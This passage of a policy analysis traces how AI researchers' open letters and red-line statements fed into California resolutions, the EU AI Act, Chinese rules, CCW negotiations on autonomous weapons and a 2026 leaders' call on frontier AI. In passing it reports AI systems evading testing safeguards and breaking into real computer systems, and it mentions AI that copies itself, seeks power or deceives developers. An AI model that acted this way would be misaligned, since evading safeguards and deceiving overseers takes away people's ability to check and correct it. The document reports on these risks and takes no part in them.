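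Statements can also change what people expect of one another. An employee who privately wants AI development to slow down may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A secret poll of the same 1,171 people could have measured their opinions without showing them who agreed with them.

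A third route is later citation. The World Economic Forum article on red lines refers to the Beijing statement of a year earlier, and the organisers of the Global Call mention that top scientists from the US and China had already asked for specific red lines. These citations are limited evidence of influence because Russell co-wrote the article, helped to convene the scientists who met in Beijing, and founded one of the three organisations behind the Global Call. A citation by a regulator who had no part in any of these efforts would be much stronger evidence.

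Critics reply that statements can take the place of action. Metzinger, who had failed to get red lines into the EU's ethics guidelines, accused industry of cultivating ethical debates to buy time and delay regulation. A company that has signed a set of principles can point to them when a legislator asks whether a law is necessary, and the legislator may be persuaded that it isn't. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes the leaked text that the organisers of the February 2025 summit wanted governments to sign as "bereft of firm commitments and concrete actions". A government can sign such a text to appear to be acting on AI without taking any action.

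The signatories of the weapons pledge and the Global Call can fairly say they never meant their texts as substitutes for binding rules. The pledge calls for laws and presents the personal promise as a stopgap, and the Global Call calls for governments to enforce the voluntary commitments companies have already made. But the people who write a statement can't control how others use it.

Events after the Paris summit fit both views. The UK had spent years promoting international cooperation on AI safety, but it joined the US in refusing to sign the summit's final statement (Opinio Juris, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, 2025). It also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The reversal shows how easily a government can abandon a position that no law requires it to hold. Yet if signing such a text had no consequences, neither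 government would have had much reason to refuse.

Cases in which keeping a promise was expensive would be better evidence. If a drone company turned down a large contract and its board minutes gave the pledge as the reason, the pledge had an effect. Legislative records would also help, because they could show whether officials cited a voluntary statement as the model for a rule, which would support the first view, or as a reason to wait, which would support the second.

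Researchers could also compare companies that signed with companies that were invited and declined. Suppose 100 robotics companies sign a weapons pledge and 100 decline, and ten in each group already do some work on autonomous weapons. Five years later, 12 of the signatories do such work, compared with 30 of the others. The pledge might explain the gap, but it might also be that companies with no interest in weapons found it easy to sign. Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at signatories that later came under new management. The new managers never chose to make the promise, so if they kept it when breaking it would have been profitable, the promise itself probably made a difference.

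## Tracing a statement's influence on legislation

A law can closely resemble a scientists' statement even if nobody who worked on it had read the statement. People who worry about the same dangers often propose the same remedies, and legislators also hear from companies, campaigners and other governments. Crediting a statement with changing the law requires evidence of how the law came about.

### Four tests

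1. **Citation:** the law, or a paper that legislators used in preparing it, names the statement.
2. **Wording:** the law shares a distinctive phrase or an unusual requirement with the statement. A common aim such as transparency is not enough.
3. **People:** somebody who wrote or organised the statement also worked on the law.
4. **Rival sources:** no older law, scandal or campaign explains the provision better.

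Citations of a statement are easy to find but can easily be overrated as evidence of influence, because the staff who write background papers like to mention well-known documents. Wording that appears in both the statement and the law is stronger evidence if the statement came first. People involved in both had an opportunity to influence the law, but may not have succeeded. Searching for other possible sources of the law's provisions takes the most work and usually settles whether the statement influenced them.

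Comparing dates can rule out a statement as the source of a law's wording. The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". Negotiators had settled that text before the scientists met in Beijing in March 2024, so it did not come from the Beijing red line on self-copying, although the two are similar. The phrase matches a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023, a day before the first IDAIS statement came out.

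### California's resolutions on the Asilomar principles

In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced ACR 215, a resolution endorsing the Asilomar principles. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) records that the Assembly adopted it in June and the Senate passed it 39 to 0 on 30 August. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy.

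ACR 215 passes the tests of citation and wording, since all it does is endorse the 23 principles. But a concurrent resolution only records the opinion of the two houses. It gives no agency a task and creates no offence, so a developer that ignored all 23 principles would not violate it. It also doesn't need the governor's signature, as the San Mateo Daily Journal noted of a similar measure.

The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls the resolution "legislation" but also says that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Readers who saw only the word "legislation" could easily think that California had made the principles law.

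A resolution can still draw legislators' attention to a subject. Kiley told Techwire that he had used this one to start a dialogue and "to put some of these issues on people's radar". He also presented it as a way to strengthen California's competitive edge, so legislators who voted for it did not necessarily support restricting AI.

In June 2023, another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, tried to repeat the endorsement with ACR 96. According to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), the Assembly passed it 74 to 0 in August, on a calendar for uncontroversial measures. The Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee nine days later and took no further action. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists it as dead.

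AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) nevertheless lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024. The legislature's two-year session ended that day, so the entry probably records the end of the session as adoption. Counts of laws based on such a database need to be checked against each bill's history.

The published history does not explain why the Senate did not adopt ACR 96. Its adoption would have changed little, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023) describes the measure as "virtually identical" to the 2018 resolution. The committee listed no organisation for or against it, which suggests that AI companies did not expect it to burden them.

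CalMatters' *SCR 17* (2023) describes a resolution on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that passed in August 2023. In it, the legislature commits itself to "examining and implementing" the blueprint's principles in its own laws. The commitment can't be enforced in court, but voters could ask legislators which principles they had implemented.

Another measure that failed in 2023 was a resolution urging the US government to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its text, in CalMatters (2023), quotes the Asilomar principle on planning for advanced AI and continues, "Unfortunately, this level of planning and management is not happening". The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, published that March, has the same quotation followed by the same words. This match in wording is closer than for most laws, and the letter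 clearly influenced the resolution, but the resolution never got past its first committee.

### A California law that came with a citation

In 2025 the legislature passed a binding law, AB 316, after a committee had read about the Asilomar principles. In lawsuits over harm involving AI, the law bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

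The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing analysis, *AB 316* (2025), mentions both the principles and ACR 215. It calls the principles "aspirational rather than prescriptive" and quotes as one of their key admonitions that people should "recognize that [AI's] risks are potentially catastrophic or existential". That wording appears in none of the 23 principles and looks like a loose paraphrase of principle 21, on risks.

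AB 316 therefore passes the citation test but does poorly on the others. Its rule overlaps with principle 9, which gives designers and builders responsibility for how people use AI, but the wording is different. The bill's sponsors were the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety. There are better explanations for the bill in the same analysis. California law already held people responsible for harm they carelessly caused, and Air Canada had recently argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" after it gave a passenger the wrong advice about a discount. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02. The legislature would probably have passed AB 316 even without the Asilomar meeting.

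California's Senate Bill 53, which covers frontier AI developers, has a much clearer scientific source. In the law's findings, the legislature mentions a working group of experts that the governor convened in 2024 to advise on frontier models. A government has more reason to read advice it commissioned than an open letter.

### How the EU's expert group dropped its red lines

The European Commission's expert group had a list of red lines well before it published anything. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* reports that a leaked early draft listed uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory". When the group published a draft for comment in December 2018, the red lines had become "critical concerns", and the group admitted that it disagreed about them. Faegre Drinker's *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* lists five:

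- identifying people without their consent
- AI systems that conceal what they are
- mass scoring of citizens without their consent
- lethal autonomous weapons
- longer-term concerns, such as artificial consciousness and unsupervised AI that improves itself

The AI HLEG's *Draft AI Ethics Guidelines* kept one prohibition elsewhere in the text, stating that "citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". The final guidelines of April 2019 replaced this with conditions. Legal Futures reports that a scoring system had to be transparent and fair, and people had to be able to challenge discriminatory scores.

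Thomas Metzinger, who had worked on the red lines, blamed the group's industry members for their removal. The leaked draft confirms that the group once had red lines, but not who removed them. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment and agrees with his complaint about "ethical white-washing". However, Haggstrom is not an independent witness, because he had helped Metzinger prepare passages that the group did not use.

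Industry pressure is a weaker explanation for the treatment of long-term risks. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the guidelines kept the section on these risks. The draft's concern about self-improving AI had been close to Asilomar principle 22. The group reduced the section to a footnote even though Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a natural advocate for the idea, was one of its 52 experts.

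Smuha (2019), the lawyer who had coordinated the group for the Commission, gave the closest thing to an official reply in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, though she wrote in her own name. She said the group adopted the text by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the others. Any member could have refused to sign and published a dissent, but none did. She also pointed out that some principles remained absolute. The final text says that if no ethically acceptable compromise exists, work on the system "should not proceed in that form".

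The argument from consensus is weak, because a rule that prevents a majority from imposing a red line also helps a minority keep one out. The lack of dissents doesn't show that everyone was satisfied, either. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger calls the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject. The passage on unacceptable compromises is useful, but it names no prohibited use, so the developer has to decide when it applies.

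Smuha's best answer is that the guidelines were only half of the group's work. In June 2019 the same experts published recommendations urging governments to explore binding rules on the critical concerns and to ban mass-scale scoring of individuals. The group had thus proposed a red line to lawmakers within three months of Metzinger's complaint that none were left.

### What the AI Act prohibits

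The AI Act became law in August 2024. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to fine violators since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

| Prohibited practice | Main limit | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Covers only manipulation that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Commission proposal, 2021 |
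| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Same condition about harm | Commission proposal, 2021 |
| Social scoring | Covers only scores that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Commission proposal, 2021 |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Permits listed purposes, such as finding an abducted person | Commission proposal, 2021 |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality | Later negotiations |
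| Scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases | Covers images from the internet or security cameras | Later negotiations |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Permits medical and safety uses | Later negotiations |
| Using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation | Permits some labelling of lawfully acquired data | Later negotiations |
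| Producing sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Applies from 2 December 2026 | Amendments, 2026 |

All nine prohibitions in the Act concern what people do with AI. None bans AI systems from copying themselves, seeking power or deceiving their developers, although the Act has separate rules on assessing and reducing serious risks from the most capable models.

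The last row came from amendments that the European Parliament and the member states agreed on in May 2026. The amendments also postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the new date is August 2028.

The ban on sexual images overlaps with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose organisers had given AI-generated child abuse images as an example of something to prohibit. But the ban more likely resulted from a scandal in January 2026 over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had produced sexualised images of women and children at users' request. Politicians across Europe demanded action within days, and the ban was added to negotiations already under way.

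The Act covers more of Metzinger's original list than the ethics guidelines did, but not all of it. It bans social scoring by both companies and public authorities, and restricts facial identification. It addresses AI that conceals what it is by requiring disclosure. It excludes military systems, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

There is strong evidence that the expert group influenced other parts of the Act. The preamble cites its 2019 guidelines, and the Commission said in 2021 that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from them. Some requirements, such as human oversight and technical robustness, have the same names in both texts. The group passes all four tests on these points, since it was working for the Commission and no other source fits as well.

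Its influence on the prohibitions is harder to establish. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI regulation. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the White Paper mostly ignored the group's proposals and that the Commission had not even sent them a copy. Others also pressed the Commission before it proposed bans in April 2021. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* urged it to set red lines after the guidelines came out, and more than 60 civil society organisations made the same demand in January 2021. An Access Now employee was also in the expert group, so the two organisations' influence can't be fully separated. The group's proposal on scoring probably helped, but the evidence doesn't show that it was decisive.

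### Barcelona's demands and the Act

The Barcelona Declaration of 2017 asked for disclosure, certification and explanation, and the AI Act has provisions on all three.

| Demand in Barcelona | Provision in the Act | What is missing | Rival source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear whether a message comes from a human or an AI system, and who is behind it | Developers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content | A general duty for chatbots to name their operators | California's 2018 law on automated accounts |
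| Have a public authority certify AI before widespread use | High-risk systems need an assessment before they reach the market | A public certifier; most developers may assess their own systems | The EU's long-standing product safety rules |
| Explain decisions to the people affected and let them challenge the reasoning | People can ask for an explanation of certain important decisions involving high-risk systems | A new right to challenge the decision | The EU's data protection law of 2016 |

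Disclosure is the closest match. The declaration even suggested watermarking, and the Act requires developers to mark generated text, images, sound and video so that machines can detect them. However, others had taken up the idea in the meantime. California passed a law in 2018 against automated accounts that hide what they are to sell something or sway a vote. None of the principles the state had endorsed a few weeks earlier requires this kind of disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Commission Proposes Ethical Guidelines for AI* (2019) describes a similar requirement in the expert group's draft for developers to let people know, or find out on request, that they were dealing with a machine.

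The resemblance on certification is mostly superficial. Under the Act, an employer's recruitment software would usually need only its developer's own assessment. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and products that already needed independent approval, such as many medical devices. The EU has regulated products this way for decades, which is why toys and electrical appliances carry the CE mark.

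The declaration may even have taken this demand from the legislature. It mentioned that the European Parliament wanted an agency for robotics and AI, which a parliamentary resolution had proposed in February 2017, three weeks before the Barcelona meeting. Three years later, a committee of the Parliament asked for an AI law in its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). The report listed that resolution and the expert group's guidelines among its sources, but not the Barcelona Declaration or the Asilomar principles.

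The Act's right to an explanation covers only some of the declaration's examples. It covers credit scoring and assessments of whether an offender will reoffend, which are high-risk uses. It covers insurance only for life and health policies, and the Act generally keeps tax administration out of the high-risk category for law enforcement. The right to contest a decision comes from data protection law and applies to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The EU adopted that law in April 2016, eleven months before anyone signed the declaration in Barcelona.

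Steels and López de Mántaras, who led the Barcelona meeting, were not in the expert group, and the survey of earlier principles in the group's draft does not include their declaration. The similarities show that the signatories anticipated much of what Europe would later regulate, but they are not evidence that the declaration led to that regulation.

The Asilomar principles have a better documented route into European policy, although little of their content remained in it. The survey in the draft came from AI4People, a project that included Floridi and Dignum and had combined Asilomar with five other sets of principles. It reduced them to five principles: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, be fair, and make AI explicable. The first four came from medical ethics. The group that wrote the draft dropped "do good" from its final list, and the Act's preamble cites the seven more specific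 requirements that the group derived from the other four. An organiser could truthfully claim that European officials considered the Asilomar principles, but would struggle to find a provision in the Act that depends on them.

### Red lines in Chinese policy

Two Chinese government advisers called for limits on AI at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. Ji reports in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'* that Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary general of China's cabinet, wanted "careful scrutiny" of AI that replaces workers without improving services or helping the environment. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, suggested drawing clear red lines for the uses of AI.

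Jiang's request is not for a red line in the strict sense, because officials would weigh the lost jobs against other benefits. Xue did ask for red lines, and he had signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing in March 2024. Because he advises the government, the scientists' ideas could reach Chinese law through him. But he had headed the government's expert committee on AI governance since 2019, so his interest in the subject did not depend on IDAIS. The Boao discussion was about jobs and data security, neither of which is among the five Beijing red lines.

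China already has binding rules on AI, and many of the firmest concern content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to prevent it from producing material that incites people to overthrow the state or promotes terrorism, among other things. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's data. This labelling rule is at least as close as the AI Act to the watermarking suggested in the Barcelona statement, but the similarity is no reason to assume that Chinese regulators took the idea from it.

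On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) from the Chinese news site ifeng. Such standards could apply to training and testing as well as to finished products, as the red line on self-copying would require. But the rules have not been written yet, so nobody can compare their wording with the Beijing statement. The plan for a law also predates IDAIS, as China's cabinet put an AI law on its legislative agenda in June 2023, four months before the scientists first met.

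Some provisions would be much better evidence of influence if they appeared in the eventual law or standards. One is a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance", the unusual condition in the Beijing text. Another is compulsory registration of training runs above a set amount of computing power. A researcher would then need to find out whether Xue or another signatory advised on the draft, and whether Chinese officials took the provision from a foreign law instead.

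## From scientists' calls to agreements between states

Governments have spent more time on autonomous weapons than on any other danger for which scientists have proposed red lines. States put the subject on the UN's agenda in 2013, and AI researchers have written open letters about it since 2015. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Most wanted to, but the convention works by consensus, and a few states refused.

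### The letters of 2015 and 2017

The Future of Life Institute published the first letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. More than 1,000 people had signed it by then, including Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

The signatories argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, so anyone who can buy small drones and write software could build them. They expected that if one major power developed these weapons, others would follow until the weapons became "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who match a description and kills them. They did not count cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones as autonomous weapons.

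This is a use red line, but the words "offensive" and "meaningful" are hard to apply. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles is defensive on a ship in port but arguably offensive on a ship attacking a coast. "Meaningful" control could mean choosing each target or only switching the weapon on.

In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies in 26 countries wrote to the CCW's member states. They warned of a "third revolution in warfare" and asked the states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Many newspapers reported that the letter called for a ban, but it did not. The organisers released the letter on the day a new UN expert group was due to meet for the first time. The UN had cancelled that meeting because some states had not paid their contributions, and the group started work in November instead.

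Neither letter can have put the subject on the UN's agenda, since expert meetings began in 2014. They gave campaigners and sympathetic diplomats a list of respected names to cite. The Future of Life Institute has since moved from collecting signatures, including those on its 2018 pledge, to working with governments. Its *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a forum in New York that the institute sponsored with six governments, the UN human rights office and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

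### Five mandates in thirteen years

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980. Its parties add protocols, each with rules on one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The most recent of the five protocols dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The convention's attraction is that its 128 parties include, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, all the major military powers, which is not true of some other weapons treaties.

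The parties have given their experts five successive tasks on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the early tasks, and UN (2022) and UN (2025) record the work on the later ones.

| Year of decision | What the experts were to do | With what |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss | Questions about the technology |
| 2016 | Explore and agree on | Possible recommendations |
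| 2021 | Elaborate | Possible measures |
| 2023 | Consider and formulate | A set of elements of an instrument |
| 2026 | Elaborate | An instrument |

The last column shows slow progress towards a legal text, but there is much less progress in the verbs states chose. They used "elaborate" in 2021 and returned to it in 2026.

The Dutch chair drafted the elements under the 2023 mandate and revised them from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to negotiate from, and a year later over 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the UN (2026) that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026) reported on 4 September, in *Opposition by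 US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that the two countries had already made diplomats doubt that anything would come of the talks.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first morning. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes this as a dispute over the rights of observers. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that delegates worked around the objection by meeting informally, but without observers such as the European Union.

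Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week:

1. **The starting text:** states would negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee, had proposed fifteen days of talks in each of the two years.
2. **Thursday evening:** the main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words that somebody disputes. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
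3. **Friday afternoon:** a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
4. **Friday night:** this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
5. **About 2:00 on Saturday:** states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
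6. **By 3:30:** "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding, Jurist reports.

Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his view of Russian and American motives is partisan. But his account of the wording matches the final decision and the press reports that Stanciuc summarises.

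Under the consensus rule, one objection stops a decision, however many states support it. This helps whichever side can accept the talks failing. Russia faced no rules on autonomous weapons before the conference and would have faced none if the conference had collapsed, which suited it. The treaty's supporters would have lost the talks, because the experts had completed their three-year mandate. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Together, their concessions removed the treaty, though each was sensible if the alternative was no process at all.

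The change of verb probably did less damage than the other changes. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a binding treaty five years later. But the committee's mandate specified a convention, and it could adopt text by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The CCW experts have neither advantage. A drafter with limited bargaining power should therefore give priority to "protocol" and a voting rule over "negotiate".

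Opinions of the result depended on what people had expected. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the talks, called it "a significant step forward" (FDFA, *Press releases*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, acknowledged that it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

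The Swiss are right that no earlier mandate had called for a whole instrument. But in 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, and the new timetable doesn't guarantee one even in 2028.

### Who was for and against

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, but during the conference it published the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Each figure is correct only for what it specifically measures.

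| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Should the CCW advance to negotiations on an instrument? (UN committee vote, 29 October 2026) | 163 | 5, with 9 abstaining |
| Does the country support a binding instrument? (campaign count, worldwide) | 130 | About a dozen |
| Does the country support a binding instrument, or is it open to negotiating one? (campaign count, mid-conference) | 98 | Not given |
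| Is the country ready to negotiate from the experts' draft? (campaign count, September 2026) | Over 70 | Not given |

The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea cast the five no votes in October. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had opposed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, so the opponents now include the United States, the world's strongest military power.

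Fewer states support a binding treaty than the 163 that voted for the resolution, because it did not specify that the instrument had to be binding. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding rules in Geneva. None of the four had voted against the resolution in October. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". The campaign's headline goes too far, since the 98 states include some that were only open to negotiating, according to Jurist.

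The fullest case against a treaty is in a US working paper of 4 November, which Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, summarises. The US proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text, for these reasons:

- The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons.
- States can agree on non-binding rules faster and update them as the technology changes.
- A treaty would create a separate set of rules for the countries that ratify it.
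- Nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or cause excessive injury.
- Autonomous functions can make weapons more accurate and so reduce the danger to civilians.

The last point is a serious argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one against the rules that supporters want. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has asked for bans on weapons that target people and on weapons whose effects humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. Both bans could still allow a system that shoots down missiles more accurately than a person. The objection about separate rules applies to every treaty that some countries decline to join.

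The US position has also hardened. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that treaty talks were likely to fail because states disagreed on fundamentals. It said states should first clarify how existing law applies, and could then "responsibly develop" a treaty. The experts agreed on elements of an instrument in September 2026, which is at least part of that groundwork, but the US now considers a treaty unnecessary.

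Russia made a similar argument about existing law and added that the talks had to balance humanitarian concerns against the needs of defence. Its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Both countries also have practical reasons for their positions. Drones are central to the war in Ukraine, and in October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

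Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines and later cluster munitions, willing states wrote their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. The US, Russia and China joined neither. Members can also leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty in 2025 because they feared Russia. Even so, a treaty of 130 countries would limit many armies that could otherwise buy autonomous drones, and might make the weapons harder to sell. The same approach would achieve much less for frontier AI, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of it.

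### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US, Britain and France had made a similar commitment two years earlier, but China had not.

The two presidents could agree because they gave up very little. Neither wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him, so each had a reason to keep humans in control of his country's nuclear weapons even if the other did not. That also made verification less urgent. Drones are different, because a country that refuses to let its drones choose their own targets may lose battles to a rival that allows it. A country gains no comparable advantage by giving up control of its own nuclear weapons.

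The red line covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still analyse satellite images, conclude that missiles are on their way and recommend a response to a president who has ten minutes to decide and no other source of information. A human would make the decision, as the statement requires, but it would be based on the AI system's judgement. A stricter text would also require people to confirm a warning using data that the AI system had not processed.

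Biden and Xi's affirmation of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons has not become a treaty. Each government published it in its own account of the meeting, without defining control or providing a way to check compliance. Before Biden left office two months later, Congress wrote into the defence act for 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that nuclear use requires "positive human actions". This provision is a statement of policy and creates no offence, but it did not lapse when Biden left office. Russia, which has the largest stock of nuclear warheads, took no part in the affirmation.

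The Lima statement is the best evidence that the two leading AI powers can accept a red line, but it is much weaker evidence that they would accept one either of them wanted to cross.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the governments of Finland and Norway launched an appeal that resembles the scientists' statements but has politicians as its signatories. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. The leaders mention AI systems that have recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems, and they insist that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They then make three requests:

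1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

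Unlike scientists, the leaders who signed can pass laws. Their first request, for mandatory testing, is oddly addressed to companies, which can't impose it on one another. The leaders could require testing in their own countries, but they don't promise to. The second request applies to their own governments, so voters in Spain or Kenya can ask what their government has done about it.

The text contains no red line and no date. Even under the third request, which goes furthest, states would only "explore" an institution, and crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting without requiring anyone to stop training or withdraw a model.

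The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but nobody from a country with nuclear weapons. More than 27 leaders have now signed, but those of the United States and China have not. China's absence does not necessarily mean it opposes an international body, since it proposed its own world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025.

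Türk has called for red lines on AI as well as on weapons, but President Trump has rejected global control of AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejected "centralized control and global governance". Eight days after the leaders' call, Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with AI companies.

A government's support for a general appeal about AI is also a poor guide to what it will accept on a particular subject. Turkey's foreign minister was among the first 22 leaders to call for human control of AI. Two months later, according to the diplomats who spoke to Politico, Turkey resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons.

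### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call of September 2025 asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. With only weeks left, they have not reached such an agreement or begun negotiating one. There has been a little more progress in some of the six fields that the campaign's workshops settled on.

| Field | Closest agreement between states | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass manipulation | The EU's ban on AI that manipulates people in harmful ways | Only in the EU, and before the call |
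| Children's safety | The EU's ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material, in force since 2 December 2026 | Only in the EU |
| Loss of control | The leaders' call of September 2026 | No |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Treaties on chemical and biological weapons | No; they ban the weapons but set no limit for AI models |
| Offensive hacking | The UN cybercrime convention, open for signature since October 2025 | No; it covers people who hack, whatever tools they use |
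| Lethal autonomous weapons | The CCW mandate to elaborate an instrument | No; work continues to 2028 |

Several states agreed on only one new, enforceable prohibition within the period, on child abuse material, and the Grok scandal explains it better than the campaign does. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons matches another of the campaign's aims, but it came ten months before the call and has no enforcement mechanism.

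The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, its framework convention, for signature in September 2024, and the US and the EU both signed. Each party must assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. The convention doesn't name any such uses, and it excludes national defence.

Fifteen months was too short a time to agree a world treaty. The committee on cybercrime took five years from its creation to agree a text, even though most states already treated its subject as a crime. The organisers may have known this and chosen a close date to create pressure. If so, the leaders' call is the best evidence they have that the pressure worked, and its text does not mention the Global Call. A deadline for opening negotiations, with a named forum and a voting rule, would have been more useful. Governments could have met it, and missing it would have shown which of them were unwilling.

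### One broad treaty or several narrow ones

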